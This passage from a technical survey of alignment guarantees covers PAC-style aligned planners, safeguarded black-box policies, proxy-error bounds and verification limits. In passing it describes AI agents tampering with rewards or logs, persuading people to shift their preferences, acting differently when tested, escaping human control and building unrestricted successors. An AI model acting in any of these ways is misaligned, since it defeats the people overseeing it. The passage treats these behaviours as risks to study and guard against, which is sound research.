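With q = 1 this is the average utility, and as q goes to −∞ it approaches the utility of the worst-off person. The true value of a policy from state s onward, 𝒲^π(s), is the expected discounted total of W. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* with tolerances δ and ε if, for any state s,

𝒲^π(s) ≥ max 𝒲^π′(s) − ε with probability at least 1 − δ

where the maximum is over all policies π′. This is a regret bound, but on the true objective instead of a proxy.

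Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such policies exist by constructing one. It uses a *world model*, which estimates the probability of each next state after each action, and plans as follows:

1. For every available action, it draws C possible next states from the world model.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues until it has looked H steps ahead.
3. To estimate the welfare that an action produces, it draws K further next states and asks n randomly chosen people, the *assessors*, to rate them.
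4. It works backwards through the tree, keeping the best action in each imagined state, and then takes the first action with the highest estimated value.

The amount of work is enormous, but it does not depend on how many states society could be in, so the method applies even if there are infinitely many. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, there are two actions, δ is 0.05 and the tolerance is 10% of the range of possible values. Even with a perfect world model, the theorem's formulas give H = 64, K of about 740 million and C of about 60 billion. A single decision would require simulating more than 10^700 states. If welfare is average utility, the number of assessors is n = N/(1 + N/(2K)), which is over 99% of the population when N is ten million.

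Sampling works poorly for some measures of welfare. If welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, a sample of n people from a population of N misses that person with probability 1 − n/N. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude this case from their theorems. They also concede that the policy is resource-intensive when the tolerance is small.

People can't rate 10^700 hypothetical societies, so any practical version would need a model that predicts their ratings. That model would be a proxy objective, and the theorem has no term for the model's errors. The theorem also assumes that assessors can observe and evaluate the whole state of society and that their preferences never change. It treats their approval as the true objective even if they would approve a persuasive falsehood.

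### The accuracy of the world model

The world model must also meet a strict condition. For every state and action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities of the next state and the model's must be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8Δ²)

where Δ is the range of possible values. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1Δ, this is 0.01 × 0.0001 / 8 = 1.25 × 10^−7.

The number is so small because errors are multiplied twice. A divergence of d can shift an expected value by up to √(2d)·Δ in a single step. Over the planning horizon, this error grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Choosing the action with the highest estimate can then lose up to 2/(1 − γ), or 20, times the error in the estimates. The total loss is therefore at most 200 × √(2d)·Δ, and this bound is below 0.1Δ only if d is below 1.25 × 10^−7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on d falls to 1.25 × 10^−11.

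If an event has a true probability of 50%, a divergence of 1.25 × 10^−7 allows the model to be off by up to 0.025 percentage points. Estimating the probability that precisely with 95% confidence would take about 15 million observations of a single action in a single state. If the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that developers can measure the model's accuracy exactly only if they already know the true probabilities, and suggest using a conservative estimate instead.

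### Safe policies

Because of these difficulties, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker goal. A policy is *safe* with tolerances δ and ω if, in any state, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leads to states from which the best possible policy has an expected value of at least ω. The agent doesn't have to do well, but it has to avoid traps on average so that a good future remains possible.

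Their method can make any existing policy safe, including a black box such as a language model whose workings nobody understands. The planner estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the agent may take only actions whose estimate is at least

γω + U_max + α

Q consists of the immediate welfare, which is at most U_max, plus γ times the expected best value from the next state. If Q is at least γω + U_max, the expected best value from the next state must be at least ω. The margin α covers errors in the estimate. The agent then chooses among the permitted actions in the same proportions as the original policy. (The paper's formula divides by one minus the total probability of the permitted actions, but the probabilities add up to 1 only if it divides by that total.) If the original policy would take none of the permitted actions, the agent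 stops.

The world model's error contributes 2(U_max − U_min)·√(d/2)/(1 − γ)² to the margin when d is small. For utilities between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ω = 5, and with enough computation and assessors to make the rest of the margin negligible, an action needs the following estimate:

| Largest KL error of the world model | Equivalent error in a 50% probability | Estimate needed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
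| 1.25 × 10^−7 | 0.025 points | 5.55 |
| 0.00001 | 0.22 points | 5.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.71 points | 6.91 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 points | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 points | 19.6 |

With an error of 0.001, almost no action passes, and with an error of 0.01, none can. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that an inaccurate model would eventually make the agent refuse to act. Refusing to act is the right way for a safety method to fail, as long as stopping is harmless.

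The definition still permits some bad behaviour. It concerns an expected value, so it accepts an action that leads to a state worth 9 with probability 0.6 and to a trap worth 0 with probability 0.4, for an average of 5.4. It also requires only that a good policy exists, not that the agent follows it, so society could remain in a miserable state forever while better options stayed open. Finally, δ applies to each decision, so an agent with δ = 0.001 might make one destructive decision in a thousand. This last problem is easy to reduce by choosing a smaller δ, since α grows only with the square root of log(1/δ).

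### A template

These pieces suggest what a full theorem could look like. Let V(π) be the true value of everything that happens after developers deploy a policy π, and V̂(π) its value according to the proxy. V∅ and V̂∅ are the corresponding values if they deploy nothing. The harm done by π can then be written as

V∅ − V(π) = [V∅ − V̂∅] − [V̂(π) − V̂∅] + [V̂(π) − V(π)]

The brackets contain the amount by which the proxy underrates the world without the agent, the agent's gain according to the proxy, and the amount by which the proxy overrates the agent. If the coverage inequality limits the last of these, the template is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π that an optimizer of capability κ could select satisfies

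V∅ − V(π) ≤ b₀ − G(π) + s + C(π)·b

Here b₀ is a limit on the first bracket, G(π) is the measured proxy gain, and s is the sampling error in that measurement. The proxy's root mean squared error on the data is b, and C(π) is the coverage coefficient. Developers deploy the selected policy only if the right-hand side is at most η(V∅ − V⊥).

Suppose, for illustration, that V∅ − V⊥ is 1, η is 0.1, b₀ is 0.03, the measured gain is 0.2, s is 0.02 and b is 0.03. If the coverage coefficient is 5, the limit on harm is 0.03 − 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0, so the developers can deploy the agent. If the coefficient is 20, the limit is 0.45, which is too high for them to deploy it.

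This theorem is easier to prove than a regret bound because it compares deploying the agent with not deploying it. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues arises because the best replies may be rare in the data. But people have plenty of data about the world without the agent, so b₀ can be small. However, an agent that does nothing meets the template perfectly, so the theorem is useful only if it also covers some agents with a substantial gain.

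The bound has to hold for every policy the optimizer might select, because selection favours policies whose scores are too high. A fresh test set removes this problem for s, but it doesn't reduce the proxy's own error, b, because it still measures the proxy score. The bound multiplies b by C(π) because the proxy's error matters on the distribution that the policy creates.

For an agent that acts many times, C(π) has to cover whole sequences of actions. If the policy departs from the data enough to give a coefficient of 1.1 at each of 100 independent steps, the coefficient for the sequence is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A useful theorem therefore must either limit how often the agent departs from familiar behaviour or use some structure in the environment that keeps errors from multiplying.

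V(π) is defined over everything that follows deployment because the agent can enter traps. A test that returns the agent to its starting state after each episode measures a different quantity, because no mistake lasts beyond its episode. The theorem has to account for all the value lost after the agent enters a trap, either through V(π) itself or through a separate bound on the probability of entering one.

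The true objective must also stay fixed while the agent acts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where an AI system changes the preferences by which people later judge it. If V(π) used those later preferences, an agent could reduce its measured harm by persuading people to like the results. Großmann argues that the target should be fixed in advance. The measurements need similar protection, since an agent that can edit the logs can raise G(π) without improving anything. Data collected before deployment are safe from later tampering, but they may not cover what the agent later does.

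Finally, the right-hand side must be small enough at the deployed agent's capability κ. A more capable optimizer can select from more policies, and the one with the highest proxy score may lie further from the data, so a guarantee for one agent may not apply to a more capable successor.

### How the existing results compare

In the table, "assumed" means a theorem takes the condition as given, and "own method" means the result covers only agents built in a particular way.

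| Result | Harm relative to not deploying | Any policy the optimizer selects | Proxy error where the policy leads | Traps | Checkable assumptions | Informative at the capability in question | Feedback the agent can't corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-class bound | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Small classes only | Yes |
| Compression bound, Zhu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
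| Coverage bound, Tang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Near the data | Assumed |
| Quantilizer, Taylor | Partly | Own method | Yes | Partly | Partly | If the reference is very safe | Yes |
| Delegation, Kosoy | Yes | Own method | Assumed | Yes | No | No | Assumed |
| Asking for help, Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Partly | Own method | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Assumed |
| Golden Handcuffs, Ebtekar and Cohen | Partly | Own method | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
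| Aligned planner, Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Yes | Own method | Assumed | Yes | No | No | Assumed |
| Safeguarded black box, Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Partly | Yes | Assumed | On average | No | No | Assumed |
| Information lower bound, Marklund and colleagues | Partly | Exact maximizers | – | – | No | – | – |

The information lower bound has dashes because it is an impossibility result, not a guarantee.

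Kosoy's result and the aligned planner are marked "yes" for harm because they bound regret against the best policy, which also limits harm. The other results with advisers compare the agent with a mentor or reference policy, which matches the baseline only if it is what people would do anyway.

The quantilizer's limit holds for any proxy, including one that the agent has corrupted. The compression bound does not offer this protection, because it certifies the verifier's score and a model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. A short program may be able to recognize the first time the Golden Handcuffs agent tampers with its reward, in which case the agent will not do so before a mentor has.

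That protection requires a very large imagined penalty L, which explains the "no" for informativeness. L has to double for each extra bit in the shortest description of an event, so a 100-bit description requires an L of at least about 10^30. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors contains L², so with L this large it rules out nothing until well past 10^180 steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

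The results that fully handle proxy error either require the error itself as an input, as the coverage bound does, or rely on a reference policy or mentor instead of the proxy.

### Can developers check the assumptions?

Some theorems avoid the coverage coefficient by assuming that the proxy is accurate everywhere. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) bounds the probability that an assistant fails to remain under human control, assuming that its learned utility is within ε of the true utility for every possible history. An assistant that exactly maximizes the learned utility then has a regret of at most 2ε. If an unsafe first action lowers true utility by at least Δ₁, the assistant takes one with probability at most 2ε/Δ₁, or 4% for ε = 0.01 and Δ₁ = 0.5. But to check the assumption, developers would have to know the true utility of every history.

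The argument that nobody can check such assumptions starts with the example of the two companies that have identical labels but whose customers want different things. This example rules out any check that uses only the labels.

Testing the proxy against the truth on a sample helps, but a few errors are enough to defeat it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider developers who approve a proxy if it disagrees with human values in at most a fraction β of all states. They call a proxy catastrophic if every sufficiently powerful optimizer would use it to bring about the worst possible state. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches:

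| Setting | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but maximizing it causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, there is always a catastrophic proxy that is wrong about only one state. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and testers who try settings at random need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the one the proxy gets wrong.

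The result is less severe if people consider many states perfect, with a value of 1. A proxy then leads every optimizer to the worst state only if it also scores all the perfect states too low. If a tenth of the states are perfect, such a proxy has to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states, and testers would quickly notice. But a proxy that rates the crash and the perfect states equally can still pass, and some optimizers would then choose the crash. These theorems show that dangerous proxies can pass the test, but they don't show how often training produces them. They also concern unlimited optimization, and Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit it, such as quantilizers.

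Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a finite set of behavioural tests can't in general identify an agent's objective if the agent's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested.

Computation also limits what can be verified. Großmann surveys results on verifying AI systems, including a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward neural network has a given non-trivial alignment property on every input. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can solve them all, however long it runs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove that no verification method can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (approving every aligned system) and tractable (running in a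 reasonable time) at once.

These hardness results leave room for a useful safety theorem, because the test it relies on doesn't have to recognize every safe agent. Developers can use a fast test that rejects many safe agents, as long as it never approves a dangerous one and approves some useful ones. They can also design the agent to be easy to check. Großmann notes that the hardness results describe the worst case and that restricted systems may be verifiable.

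There are also positive results. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that under certain conditions a constant number of questions is enough to verify whether an agent's values match a person's, exactly or approximately, across infinitely many environments. For example, if the person's reward and the agent's are both weighted sums of the same ten known features, ten well-chosen questions about how the agent scores outcomes reveal all its weights. If the agent's weights match the person's, the two agree about every outcome, including ones that nobody has tested. But the tester needs to know the person's weights, the list of features has to be complete, and the agent has to answer according to the reward it will actually pursue.

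No theorem that relies on an accurate proxy can meet the requirement if "without access to the true objective" means with no information about it at all. A weaker version, which lets people find out the truth about a sample of cases, can be met for some tasks. In the parcel example, auditors can check replies against the order records. If they check 10,000 of the reference policy's replies and the proxy is right about all of them, its mean squared error is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, and b is below 0.017. If the developers accept an overestimate of at most 0.1, the coverage coefficient can be as high as 5.8, which allows them to choose the best of 66 replies. If the proxy were right in all of a million audits, they could choose the best of about 6,700.

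The developers can check each part of this argument. They can calculate the coverage coefficient from n, and the auditors estimate b without writing down the true objective. The developers can justify more optimization with more audits, but only a limited amount for any finite number of audits. The guarantee covers only single replies to messages like those in the sample, and it requires auditors who can recognize a bad reply.

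For many decisions, nobody can learn the outcome in time. An auditor can't look up whether a change to an energy grid's software will cause a blackout in ten years. Developers could still rely on a quantilizer or a mentor, whose guarantees don't require an accurate proxy, but they would need evidence that the reference policy or mentor rarely makes dangerous changes. Collecting that evidence also requires someone who can tell which changes are dangerous.
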